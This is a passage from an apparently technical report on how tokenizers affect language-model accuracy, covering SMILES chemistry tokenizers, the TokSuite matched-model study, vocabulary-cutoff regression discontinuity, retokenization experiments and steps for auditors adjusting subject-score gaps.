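| nitrophenylphosphate | ni, tro, ph, en, yl, ph, os, phate | 8 | nitrophenyl, phosphate | 2 |

In "acetaminophen", the piece "tam" joins the last letter of "acet" to the first two letters of "amino". The systematic name "nitrophenylphosphate" describes a nitro group on a benzene ring attached to a phosphate, but only "phosphate" is even partly recognizable in the eight pieces BERT produces. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. Current language models have several times as many, so they probably split common drug names into fewer pieces.

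Full IUPAC names also contain digits, hyphens and brackets. The IUPAC name for acetaminophen is N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide, where the 4 gives the position of a group on the ring. Llama 3's pattern cuts this name into five chunks: `N`, `-(`, `4`, `-hydroxyphenyl` and `)acetamide`. It cuts the SMILES string, `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1`, into nine chunks and keeps the drug name as one. Each chunk needs at least one token, so the minimum number of tokens for the molecule depends on the notation.

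### Characters, atoms or fragments

Developers of models that read only molecules have tried tokens of three sizes. A character-level tokenizer splits `Cl` (chlorine) into `C` and `l`, so the token for carbon is also the first token of chlorine. An atom-level tokenizer keeps `Cl` whole and usually treats a bracketed atom as one token. A substructure tokenizer starts from atoms and merges frequent neighbours, as byte-pair encoding does with letters, so a common group such as `C(=O)O` can become a single token.

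Atom-level tokenizers cannot list every bracketed atom that SMILES allows. Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan (2024), in *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models*, calculate that there are about 28 trillion. Tokenizers with a fixed list replace any bracketed atom not on it with an unknown token. Two substructure tokenizers of this kind, SPE and APE, did this for 18.9% of their tokens on a standard benchmark of mostly small organic molecules and for about half on a set of metal complexes. The replacement can remove chemically important information. For example, the cancer drug cisplatin differs from an ineffective compound only in the arrangement of its atoms, which SMILES records inside the brackets.

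The tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma never produced an unknown token in this comparison, but they can use one token for two different things. ChemBERTa, a chemistry model with a byte-pair tokenizer, uses the same token for `Sc`, a sulfur atom bonded to an aromatic carbon, and `[Sc]`, which is scandium. Wadell and colleagues built Smirk, a tokenizer with only 165 tokens, which avoids both unknown tokens and this ambiguity by splitting brackets into their parts and keeping separate tokens for elements and bonds.

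To see whether any of this changes accuracy, they used 11 tokenizers to train 18 small encoders from scratch on molecules, then tested the encoders on 13 property-prediction tasks. SPE and APE lowered performance. Smirk did about as well as atom-level tokens on the organic molecules and better on the metal complexes. They conclude that a chemistry-specific tokenizer may make a model more robust but not necessarily more accurate.

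Wang, Sultan and colleagues (2026) tested vocabulary size more directly in *Chemical Language Models for Natural Products*. They trained 48 models, with 9 to 70 million parameters each, on about a million molecules made by living organisms. Each model generated 100,000 SMILES strings, and software checked whether each string described a possible molecule. The table shows the results averaged over three model architectures and two ways of dividing the data.

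| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level | 48 | 80.0% |
| Atom-level, with each atom's surroundings | 1,023 | 81.3% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 60 | 79.7% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 100 | 80.8% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 1,000 | 80.2% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 7,924 | 68.8% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 30,000 | 53.8% |
| Byte-pair encoding, from an earlier model | 7,924 (about 1,700 used) | 78.4% |

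Token size has little effect on validity up to a vocabulary of 1,000, after which validity falls steeply. The larger vocabularies shortened the strings from about 70 tokens to between 10 and 20 and often made training two to four times faster, but the models produced worse molecules. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the tokens occurred too rarely for the models to learn them. The last row fits this explanation, because its tokenizer also has 7,924 entries but only about 1,700 of them occur in the data, and its models did almost as well as those with small vocabularies.

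Large tokens also seem to make parentheses harder to match. Unmatched closing parentheses account for 24% of the invalid strings with the 30,000-token vocabulary and 17% with single characters. The larger vocabulary also produces more than twice as many invalid strings, so the error is roughly three times as common. Predictions of taste and anti-cancer activity were generally better with small vocabularies too, while predictions of whether a peptide crosses a membrane depended less on the tokenizer.

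How a molecule's text is split depends on the method of choosing tokens as well as the vocabulary size. *Where to Cut, How Deep* (Heidenreich, 2026) compared byte-pair encoding with Unigram-LM, which starts from a large vocabulary and removes the least useful pieces. In 22 comparisons using the same molecules and target vocabulary size, the two methods never shared more than about 16% of their learned pieces, and Unigram-LM used 29% to 41% more tokens on new molecules. Heidenreich trained no language models, so the comparison doesn't show which method leads to better answers.

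All of these models read only molecules, but an auditor usually tests a model that also reads English. In *FORGE*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) adapted such a model, the small Qwen3-0.6B. They added atom-level tokens for SMILES because byte-pair encoding can split the same fragment differently in different molecules, as Llama 3 does with the two acid groups above. They trained the model to rank the fragments of a molecule by how much each contributes to a property such as solubility. It beat the version with Qwen3's ordinary tokenizer on all 13 held-out ranking tasks.

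### Adding 17,795 tokens to Llama 3

Kalamkar and colleagues instead gave a general model larger chemistry tokens. They collected the SMILES strings in patents and two chemistry datasets, split them into atoms and repeatedly merged the most frequent pair of neighbours until no pair occurred more than three times. This produced 16,795 new tokens. Another 1,000 came from ordinary text and include "mmol" and "embodiment", a word common in patents.

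The extended tokenizer cut the median SMILES string from 41 tokens to 10, and 4% of the strings, including toluene's, became a single token. Glutamic acid now takes three tokens, `N[C@@H](C`, `CC(=O)O)` and `C(=O)O`, instead of 16. These boundaries are also imperfect, because the second token closes a parenthesis that the first one opened, and the two identical acid groups are still in different tokens.

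They then continued training Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, once with its original vocabulary and once with the extended one. Both runs used 16.4 billion tokens, half from general web text and the rest from patents, chemistry papers and collections of chemistry questions and descriptions. The table gives the number of exactly correct answers to questions that they had kept out of training.

| Task | Questions | Llama 3 8B before | Original vocabulary | Extended vocabulary |
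|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 4,062 | 2 | 201 | 2,507 |
| Predict the starting materials | 4,156 | 0 | 22 | 1,366 |
| IUPAC name to SMILES | 2,993 | 1 | 139 | 1,695 |
| SMILES to IUPAC name | 2,993 | 0 | 7 | 171 |
| IUPAC name to formula | 2,993 | 166 | 127 | 289 |
| SMILES to formula | 2,993 | 21 | 357 | 77 |

In reaction prediction, accuracy rose from 5% with the original vocabulary to 62% with the extended one. Training taught the model with the original vocabulary to write valid SMILES, reducing its invalid answers from 612 to 60, but the average similarity of its products to the correct ones stayed at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with the extended vocabulary wrote 8 invalid answers, and its average similarity was 0.84.

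The extended model also described molecules slightly better and was better at predicting side effects, toxicity and whether a drug can enter the brain. It did worse on a few tasks, which contradicts Kalamkar and colleagues' claim that it consistently outperformed the model with the original vocabulary. Correct conversions from SMILES to a formula fell from 357 to 77, the typical error in predicting solubility rose from 5.42 to 5.68, and the score for predicting activity against HIV fell from 0.07 to 0.06.

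The solubility result is weak evidence about tokenization, because both trained models did far worse than the untrained one, whose error was 1.95. The error for lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, fell from 59.9 to 31.1. Real values span only a few units, so some of both models' predictions must have been far outside that range.

### Whether large tokens hide the atoms

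The drop in SMILES-to-formula conversion is more informative, because a formula requires the model to count atoms. The extended tokenizer splits methyl 4-methylbenzoate into two tokens:

$$\underbrace{\texttt{COC(=O)}}_{\text{C}_2\text{H}_3\text{O}_2} + \underbrace{\texttt{c1ccc(C)cc1}}_{\text{C}_7\text{H}_7} = \text{C}_9\text{H}_{10}\text{O}_2$$

The model's input doesn't show that the second token contains seven carbons. The model can learn what a token contains only from training, and it may never learn this for many of the 16,795 new tokens, some of which occur only a few times.

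The other formula task supports this explanation. When the question gave an IUPAC name instead of a SMILES string, the extended model's correct formulas rose from 127 to 289. It could therefore write formulas at least as well as the other model, and it probably had trouble reading the atoms from the SMILES tokens.

However, the extended model was better at turning SMILES into IUPAC names, which also requires information about what each token contains. Names may be easier because a large token often corresponds to a named group, whereas a formula requires exact atom counts. Kalamkar and colleagues do not discuss the drop or test its cause, for example by giving the trained model the same molecules split into atoms.

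An auditor who tests a model whose tokenizer has large chemistry tokens should therefore score counting questions and reaction questions separately. A single chemistry score could hide a large gain on one and a loss on the other.

### What the experiment leaves open

Kalamkar and colleagues report no repeated runs or random seeds. A rise from 201 to 2,507 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small changes in solubility and HIV prediction could easily come from variation between runs. The fall in correct formulas is larger, but it also comes from a single pair of models.

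It is also unclear whether both models trained on the same amount of chemistry. Each made one pass over the same mixture, which suggests that they trained on the same text. If so, the extended model needed fewer tokens to cover it, and so probably less computation, which makes its lead more impressive. But the paper gives the mixture's size only in tokens, without specifying the tokenizer used to count them. If both models instead trained on the same number of tokens, the extended one trained on more molecules, and part of its lead comes from the additional data.

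The results also don't show which property of the new tokens helped, because the extended tokenizer shortened strings, moved token boundaries and added ordinary words all at once. A third model with atom-level tokens would have helped to separate these effects and to reconcile the result with that of Wang and colleagues, whose models did worse with large vocabularies. The two findings are compatible if large tokens work better than Llama 3's misplaced splits but worse than single-atom tokens.

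The most important limit for an auditor is that the original vocabulary may only have slowed learning. The model that kept it answered just 5% of the reaction questions after training on questions of the same kind, but longer training might have raised that score. The 57-point difference is therefore not an estimate of how much accuracy a finished commercial model loses to its tokenizer.

### A smaller gain from name fragments

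Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues found much less benefit from adding vocabulary in their tests of ChEmbed, a retrieval model that ranks passages by how well they match a query and doesn't write answers. The tests used 5,000 chemistry questions, each with one designated passage among 69,457 paragraphs from research papers. A question scores 1 if that passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and 0 otherwise.

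Before any chemistry training, the model averaged 0.781. Training it on 1.7 million pairs of questions and passages raised this to 0.879 with BERT's original tokenizer. With the 900 added tokens, the score was 0.869, 0.878 or 0.882, depending on the training schedule for the new tokens' vectors. **At best, the new vocabulary accounts for 0.3 of the 10.1 points gained**, and with the other two schedules the score was lower than with the original tokenizer.

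Differences this small mean little on this test. A chemist checked 50 of the questions and found that for 32 of them, the model's top ten included another strongly relevant passage that the score doesn't count.

The added tokens seemed to help more when the query asked for compounds with a given role, such as inhibitors of an enzyme. Average precision, which is higher when the right compounds appear near the top of the list, was 0.203 with the original tokenizer and 0.315 with the new tokens. But the model with the new tokens had also gone through an extra stage of training for the new vectors, so the vocabulary may not account for all of the improvement. The compound descriptions came from a source used in training, and most of them stated the compound's role. When Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues removed the words that stated the role, the score of the model with the new tokens fell to 0.091.

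## Experiments that isolate the tokenizer

Three experimental designs separate the tokenizer's effect on accuracy from the effects of other things that usually vary with it. Kalamkar and colleagues' study of chemistry tokens and Regmi and colleagues' study of 268-million-parameter Nepali-English models used different designs and did not isolate the tokenizer's effect.

| Design | What stays the same | What changes | What it measures |
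|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Architecture, starting weights, mixture of training text, number of training tokens | The whole tokenizer | Accuracy on easy questions and on altered versions of them |
| Vocabulary cutoff | One trained model | Whether a string has its own token | The probability that the model gives to the string |
| Retokenization | One trained model and the text of the question | Where the text is cut | Accuracy |

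### Fourteen models, fourteen tokenizers

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that differ only in their tokenizers. Each model has about a billion parameters, excluding its token vectors, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Most of the tokenizers come from well-known models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Two unusual ones are ByT5's, which splits text into single bytes, and TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with 32,000 entries that looks ahead before selecting a token. Where two tokenizers share a token, their models started training with the same vector for it.

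The models trained on different amounts of text, because a token covers more text in some tokenizers than in others. The ByT5 model trained on 100 GB and the XGLM model on 477 GB. Altıntaş and colleagues accepted this because equal amounts of text would have required different numbers of training steps. Any difference in the models' accuracy therefore includes the effect of training on less text, as in the Nepali experiment.

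The test starts from 40 questions that almost any model can answer, such as the capital of France. Native speakers translated them and then altered them in ways that real users do, for example by making typing errors or leaving out accents. With added questions on arithmetic and science, the test has 4,941 examples. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

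A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 20%. The table shows the average drop over the 14 models.

| Change to the question | English | Farsi | Chinese | Turkish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters instead of the usual script | – | 55% | 60% | – | – |
| Added vowel or tone marks, or wrong accents | – | 41% | 49% | – | 10% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 18% | 26% | 19% | 24% | 18% |
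| Spelling mistakes | 14% | – | – | 22% | 9% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 4% | – | – | 13% | 0% |
| Colloquial wording | 16% | 15% | 16% | 13% | – |

The Chinese figure in the first row is for Pinyin, the standard romanization, without tone marks, and the one in the second row is for Pinyin with them.

A drop that all 14 models share may not come from tokenization. The models were probably trained on very little romanized Farsi and would do poorly on it with any tokenizer. Only the differences between models show the tokenizer's effect. For romanized Farsi, the drop ranges from 40% with Gemma 2's tokenizer to 68% with Qwen3's.

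The models differ most clearly on text in decorative Unicode characters, such as circled or double-struck letters. The model with XGLM's tokenizer loses 11% of its accuracy, while the others lose between 51% and 61%. XGLM's tokenizer converts these characters to plain ones before it splits the text into tokens, so its model never receives them. A drawback is that the conversion also turns m² into m2.

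Averaged over all kinds of change, TokenMonster's model has the smallest drop, 17%, compared with 22% to 27% for the other 13. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster does well because it splits a word the same way whether or not the word is capitalized or follows a space. But its model is the least accurate on the original questions, at 76%, while the others score 80% to 88%.

A small relative drop in accuracy can be misleading, because accuracy that starts lower has less room to fall. Altıntaş and colleagues used a published method to make the Gemma 2 model predict bytes instead of tokens, without retraining it. The average relative drop fell from 26% to 17%, but accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 86% to 65%. An auditor who compares two notations should report both accuracies, not only the relative drop.

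### Fertility and accuracy with the data held fixed

The original questions are a more direct test of whether high fertility lowers accuracy. Fertility varies most in Farsi, from 1.36 tokens per word with XGLM's tokenizer to 7.74 with TokenMonster's. The models answer between 70% and 85% of the Farsi questions correctly, and the rank correlation between fertility and accuracy is −0.20, too weak to distinguish from chance with 14 models. The model that uses ByT5's tokenizer, which averages 7.72 tokens per Farsi word, scores 78%, while the model that uses GPT-4o's, which averages 1.93, scores 75%.

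Even the flattest of the 12 significant slopes in the AfriMMLU regressions, 7.9 points per token, would predict a loss of 50 points over this range of fertility. The two tests are not directly comparable, because a set of 40 easy questions can't detect small losses and the AfriMMLU questions are much harder. Still, if scarce training text produced most of those slopes, one would expect a weak relationship here, because the matched models rule out that cause.

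Altıntaş and colleagues found no significant correlation between model results on the altered questions and fertility, or any other standard measure of how finely a tokenizer splits text. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly, although both words are whole tokens.

### Numbers, formulas and diagrams

Technical notation lowered accuracy for every tokenizer. Writing expressions in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, lowered it by an average of 22%, and scientific diagrams and notation lowered it by an average of 28%. The second drop ranged from 10% with TokenMonster to 43% with Mistral's Tekken.

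One question about cubic metres shows how sensitive these small models are to notation. All 14 recognized a volume when the question contained `m^3`, but only 8 did with LaTeX's dollar signs, `$m^3$`, and only 2 when braces were added, `$m^{3}$`. The model with Qwen3's tokenizer was one of those 2, and the model with Llama 3.2's was not. Both tokenizers split `$m^{3}$` into the same four tokens (`$m`, `^{`, `3` and `}$`), so where they split it can't explain the difference.

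The chemistry examples are similar. Every model identified CH4 as methane and H2SO4 as sulfuric acid. When the question showed methane as a diagram drawn with letters and dashes, only the models with Llama's and GPT-2's tokenizers identified it. The model with GPT-4o's tokenizer failed, even though that tokenizer keeps the middle line, H-C-H, as one token, which seems like the better split. Each result comes from a single question, so any one of them could be due to chance.

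Replacing numerals with words, such as "fifteen" for 15, lowered accuracy by 35% in English and by 26% to 45% in the other languages. The byte-level model's drop in English (37%) was close to the average for all 14 models, so the drop probably has little to do with how the tokenizer splits the words.

TokSuite provides little evidence about how to split digits, because most of the numbers in its questions are too short for the alignment of digit groups to matter. The five tokenizers that make every digit a token do no better on the original technical questions than the three that group digits in threes. This holds for both arithmetic and science, although the published tables disagree about which column is which.

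### How far TokSuite's results carry over

Altıntaş and colleagues trained the model with Llama 3.2's tokenizer three times from different random starting weights. Its average drop was 24%, 26% and 27%, a spread that covers much of the range between the ordinary tokenizers. The technical results varied more, with drops of 26%, 29% and 37% on scientific notation. They also retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text. The average drops stayed close to the originals, but the drop on scientific notation rose from 36% to 51% with Gemma 2's tokenizer and from 29% to 48% with Qwen3's. Because the results for technical notation vary this much, an auditor should not use any single figure for it as a correction.

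Model size made little difference. With Llama's tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average drops of 26%, 26% and 22%. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design affects these drops more than model size, training time or data.

Their own tests of released models make this hard to accept for technical text. Qwen3 8B Base uses the same tokenizer as the suite's Qwen3 version, but was trained for far longer and on different data.

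| Model with Qwen3's tokenizer | LaTeX | Scientific notation | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | −1% | 4% | 11% |

The same tokenizer has one of the larger average drops in the suite but one of the smallest among the 20 released models in the comparison. Across all 20, the average drop is 9% for LaTeX and 12% for scientific notation. Altıntaş and colleagues think more varied training data explains the improvement. Decorative characters remain a problem, with an average drop of 46%. An auditor can avoid this problem by checking that a chemistry test copied from a textbook or PDF contains plain characters.

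The suite shows that the choice of tokenizer alone can change a model's answers. It can't show which property of the tokenizer is responsible, because the 14 tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, training text, pre-tokenizer and method at once.

### The last token to get in

Lesci and colleagues tested a much smaller change, giving one string its own token, and measured how much this changes the string's probability. For example, a model writes "hello" in one step if the word is in its vocabulary, but otherwise has to write "he" and then "llo".

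Comparing accuracy on strings inside and outside the vocabulary would not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because the strings inside are also more common. Splitting "hello" in two for a model that has a single token for it would not isolate the effect either, because the model never saw that split in training.

Their solution is regression discontinuity, a method from educational psychology that economists later took up. For example, a school might give a scholarship to every pupil who scores at least 80 on an exam. Pupils who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, so if their later results differ sharply, the scholarship is probably the cause.

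Byte-pair encoding creates a similar threshold because it adds tokens in order until the vocabulary is full. In the toy corpus, the last token added was "hug", with a count of 15. The next would have been "pun", with a count of 12, so "pun" has no token even though it is about as common as "hug".

Let *k* be a string's place in the order and *K* the last place that fits. Lesci and colleagues kept the tokenizer running past *K* to find the strings that would have come next. For each string near the cutoff, they averaged the log-probability that the trained model gives it over the places where it occurs. They then fitted a line with a jump at *K*:

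$$Y_k = a + bk + \psi W_k, \qquad W_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \le K \\ 0 & \text{if } k > K \end{cases}$$

Here *Y* is the average log-probability and *a* + *bk* describes how it changes gradually as strings get rarer. The jump *ψ* is the effect of having a token:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{string, with its own token}) - \log p(\text{string, without it})\right]$$

The method assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at *K*. This is plausible because developers fix the vocabulary size in advance, without particular strings in mind. The estimate used a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff and was stable with at least 1,000 strings on each side.

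### From nats to probabilities

In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, strings just inside the cutoff had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside it. This difference of 2.88 nats (units of natural logarithm) multiplies the probability by *e*^2.88, or about 17.8. Having its own token therefore raises a typical string's probability from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 2,250.

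| Model | Effect in nats | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million parameters, byte-pair encoding | 2.88 | 17.8 |
| 57 million parameters, WordPiece | 2.51 | 12.3 |
| 850 million parameters, byte-pair encoding | about 1 | about 2.7 |

WordPiece, the method BERT uses, also adds tokens one at a time, but favours pairs that occur together more often than expected from their separate frequencies.

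Some effect is inevitable at the start of training. An untrained model gives each of its *V* tokens a probability of about 1/*V*, so a one-token string has a log-probability of about −log *V* and a two-token string about −2 log *V*. With 32,000 tokens, the difference is 10.4 nats. In the 57-million-parameter model, training removed most of this difference within the first 2,000 steps, but it slowly grew again afterward, although a perfect model would have none.

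The tokenizer's effect is smaller in larger models, but the decline seems to level off, with little difference between 340 million and 850 million parameters. Nobody can extrapolate from this to a frontier model hundreds of times larger. All the models were trained mainly on English. The method also requires a list of the tokens that would have been added to the vocabulary next. Developers rarely publish this list, so Lesci and colleagues trained their own models.

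### Why a probability ratio is not a loss of accuracy

A model answers with the most probable option, however low its probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong answer 0.15, that both are single tokens, and that an answer's probability is divided by 2.7 if it loses its token.

| Which answer has to be split | Right answer | Wrong answer | Model's choice |
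|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.15 | Right |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 | Right |
| Only the right one | 0.11 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| Only the wrong one | 0.30 | 0.06 | Right |

The model makes a mistake in only one of the four cases. If the right answer had started at 0.90 and the wrong one at 0.05, it would have made no mistakes.

The ratio also shrinks when the model already gives the string a high probability. No probability can exceed 1, so if a string has a probability of 0.5 without its own token, adding the token can at most double it. The average of 17.8 comes from running text, where many words could come next and each has a low probability, so it doesn't carry over to questions with one clear answer.

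The estimate also measures only the effect on what the model writes, not how well it understands a question that contains a split word. An auditor can mostly avoid the effect by asking for the letter of an option, such as B, because every letter is a single token. Questions that ask the model to write out a drug name or a SMILES string are more likely to be affected, and so are tests that score each option by the probability of its text, as TokSuite does.

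### Cutting the same question differently

Retokenization measures accuracy on a finished model. In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, three instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) answered 20 English benchmarks. Each model received the questions tokenized in three ways: canonically, with tokens split at random into smaller ones, and as single characters. The table shows the average share of its original score that each model kept.

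| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 still perform well when text is split into tokens in ways they were not trained on. OLMo 2 does much worse, with some near-total failures that its average score doesn't show. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, splitting the text into single characters lowered its accuracy from 77.0% to 32.4%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Splitting text into smaller pieces generally lowered accuracy more than splitting it into larger ones.

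The ability to handle retokenized text comes from instruction tuning. Models that had only been pretrained on ordinary text produced misspelled nonsense when their input was split into single characters. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model with and without the markers that separate the user's request from the reply, and it wrote fluently only with them. An auditor should therefore retokenize input only for instruction-tuned models and leave those markers intact.

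Scores on some tasks were higher with an unusual tokenization. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which received text split into single characters in the first three tasks.

| Task | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Finding words that spell out an acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
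| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

In the arithmetic task, Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits in threes from the right, so 8492079913 became 8, 492, 079, 913. Accuracy rose by 33.7 points, nearly doubling. This experiment isolates the tokenizer better than the comma experiment with GPT-3.5 because it adds no characters. Grouping from either side also gives four tokens, so the model had no extra computation for reading the numbers.

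### Twenty-seven languages

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* repeated the experiment with six benchmarks in 27 languages. It again used instruction-tuned models, and applied the cuts to the whole question, including the answer options. The drops in the table are relative, as in TokSuite.

| Model | Accuracy with canonical cuts | Drop with random cuts | Drop with single characters |
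|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

With random cuts, Llama's score falls from 63.9% by about 15 points, a relative drop of 23.8%. The other two models lose about 7 points each. Llama's relative drop is almost twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues found for the same model in English, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the benchmarks and the methods of choosing random cuts differed.

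The English and 27-language results also differ on which kind of task loses more accuracy. In English, the models kept more of their accuracy on questions with short written answers than on multiple choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model recovers as it processes its own correctly tokenized output. Across the 27 languages, accuracy fell more on the written answers.

Random cuts add tokens to a question as well as moving the token boundaries. A further test on a translated version of ARC therefore used only cuts with a token count up to 5% below or above that of the canonical cut. The canonical scores match those of Qwen3 8B, so the results can be compared with that model's earlier results. The table shows some of the results for the longer cuts, because results for the shorter cuts cover only 12 of the 24 languages.

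| Language | Canonical | Different cuts, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Nepali | 57.6% | 50.8% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

The paper reports that the performance gap largely persists, but averaged over all 24 languages, the slightly longer cuts lower accuracy by only 2.8 points, from 78.3% to 75.5%. The slightly shorter cuts lower it by 4.0 points in their 12 languages, and cuts of any length lower it by 6.5. Part of the loss disappears when the length hardly changes, but length may not be the cause, since a cut of nearly the same length probably also moves fewer boundaries. The loss still differs greatly between languages. With the slightly longer cuts, accuracy barely falls in English and French, and it falls most in Hungarian, which uses the Latin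 alphabet.

Accuracy fell slightly less in larger models. On multilingual mathematics problems, random cuts lowered accuracy by 21.1% for Qwen3 4B, 19.9% for the 8B version and 16.2% for the 14B version. All these models are small by current standards, and neither study tested a frontier model.

### A drop does not measure the canonical tokenizer's harm

The experiment adds a new problem instead of removing the old one, so the 23.8% drop does not measure the share of Llama's accuracy that depends on tokenization. Subtracting a similar figure from a subject gap would therefore be a mistake.

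Suppose that a model would have accuracy *A* if its tokenizer did no harm. Let *h* be the points that it loses to the canonical cut and *h*′ the points it would lose to the alternative cut even if it had trained on it. Let *u* be the further loss because the alternative cut is unfamiliar. Then

$$\text{drop in points} = (A - h) - (A - h' - u) = h' + u - h$$

The auditor wants to know *h*, the harm done by the canonical cut, but *h* is subtracted in the result, so a more harmful cut produces a smaller drop. Suppose *h*′ is 12 points and *u* is 5. If the canonical cut lowers accuracy by 2 points, the drop is 15. If it lowers accuracy by 10, the drop is 7, so the more harmful tokenizer looks safer.

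Zheng and colleagues found direct evidence that unfamiliar tokenization matters. They showed Llama 3.1 8B pairs of words, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but split into tokens in an unusual way, and asked which was misspelled. The model was right 55.8% of the time, little better than guessing. When asked to repeat an unusually split word, it succeeded 92.0% of the time. The model can usually recover the word, but it responds as if the user had misspelled it.

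Training on unusual cuts should reduce *u*, but it had little effect in the multilingual study. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions, each cut in 30 ways, raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 74.8% with random cuts and from 78.3% to 81.8% with canonical cuts. The relative drop from canonical to random cuts therefore stayed at about 8.6%. This training was light, and a model trained on many different cuts from the beginning might behave differently.

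A gain in accuracy from an alternative cut is much easier to interpret than a drop. If the gain is *g* points, then *h* = *g* + *h*′ + *u*, where *h* and *h*′ are the points lost to the canonical and alternative cuts, and *u* is the points lost because the alternative is unfamiliar. The canonical cut therefore lowers accuracy by at least *g* points, as long as unfamiliarity does not help the model. By this reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B loses at least 33.7 points on ten-digit sums because its tokenizer groups digits from the left. Its gains on letter counting, acronyms and code also give lower bounds. An auditor can make these estimates directly on a finished model, but each is valid only for that model and task.

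The same approach could work in chemistry, where an auditor could split a SMILES string into atoms and see whether accuracy rises. If accuracy stays the same or falls, the result is inconclusive, because the model's unfamiliarity with the new split could offset any benefit. Retokenization can also change whether a model refuses a request, so a different answer to a sensitive question does not necessarily reflect a change in ability.

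### The languages left out

Retokenization can use only the tokens in the tokenizer's vocabulary. If a tokenizer already splits text in a language almost into single characters, there are few other ways to split it. The multilingual study therefore excluded nine languages from its main comparison: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu.

A typical Gujarati sentence can be split into tokens in about 13 ways with Qwen3's vocabulary and about 10^60 ways with Gemma 3's. Many Armenian sentences can be split in only one way with Qwen3's. A test that compares different splits of the same text is therefore weakest in languages like these, where tokenization is most likely to do harm.

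A separate table gives results on the translated ARC questions for seven of the nine.

| Language | Qwen3 8B, canonical | Qwen3 8B, characters | Gemma 3 12B, canonical | Gemma 3 12B, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 57.7% | 53.0% | 65.6% | 47.0% |
| Gujarati | 54.3% | 52.8% | 60.8% | 50.3% |
| Kannada | 47.4% | 43.8% | 56.7% | 39.6% |
| Malayalam | 38.8% | 34.0% | 46.2% | 35.5% |
| Nepali | 57.4% | 48.1% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
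| Tamil | 36.1% | 31.8% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Telugu | 42.7% | 42.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |

Splitting text into single characters lowers Qwen3's score by an average of 4 points and Gemma 3's by an average of 13. Qwen3's normal tokenizer already splits these languages far more finely than Gemma 3's, so the smaller drop doesn't show that tokenization harms Qwen3 less. In Gujarati, which Qwen3's tokenizer already splits almost into single characters, the model loses only 1.5 points.

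The table also shows how much a model's familiarity with its tokenization can matter. With canonical tokenization, Gemma 3 is more accurate than Qwen3 in all seven languages. When Gemma 3 has to read single characters, its average accuracy falls to 40.9%. That is below Qwen3's 47.8% with canonical tokens, which are also nearly single characters, but which Qwen3 was trained on. Qwen3 might be more accurate in these languages with a better tokenizer, but rearranging its existing tokens can't show by how much.

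## Adjusting a subject gap for tokenization

No single test gives tokenization's share of a subject gap. Retokenization gives a lower bound at best, and a notation swap changes how familiar the text is as well as how it splits. An auditor can learn more by combining several measurements, in this order:

1. Count the tokens in every test question with the model's own tokenizer or its provider's counting tool.
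2. Match the chemistry questions with control questions of similar difficulty, answer format and length.
3. Ask the chemistry questions again in another notation.
4. Give all the questions to a comparison model.
5. Estimate the gap that remains, with its uncertainty.

### Counting the tokens

The auditor has to count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test, because another tokenizer may split the same SMILES string quite differently. Some companies keep their tokenizer private but offer a counting service. Anthropic's *Token counting is in beta* describes one that accepts the same input as an ordinary request and returns an estimate of the total number of input tokens. The total covers the whole request, including any standing instructions, but the parts that stay the same cancel when the auditor subtracts the count for one version of a question from the count for another.

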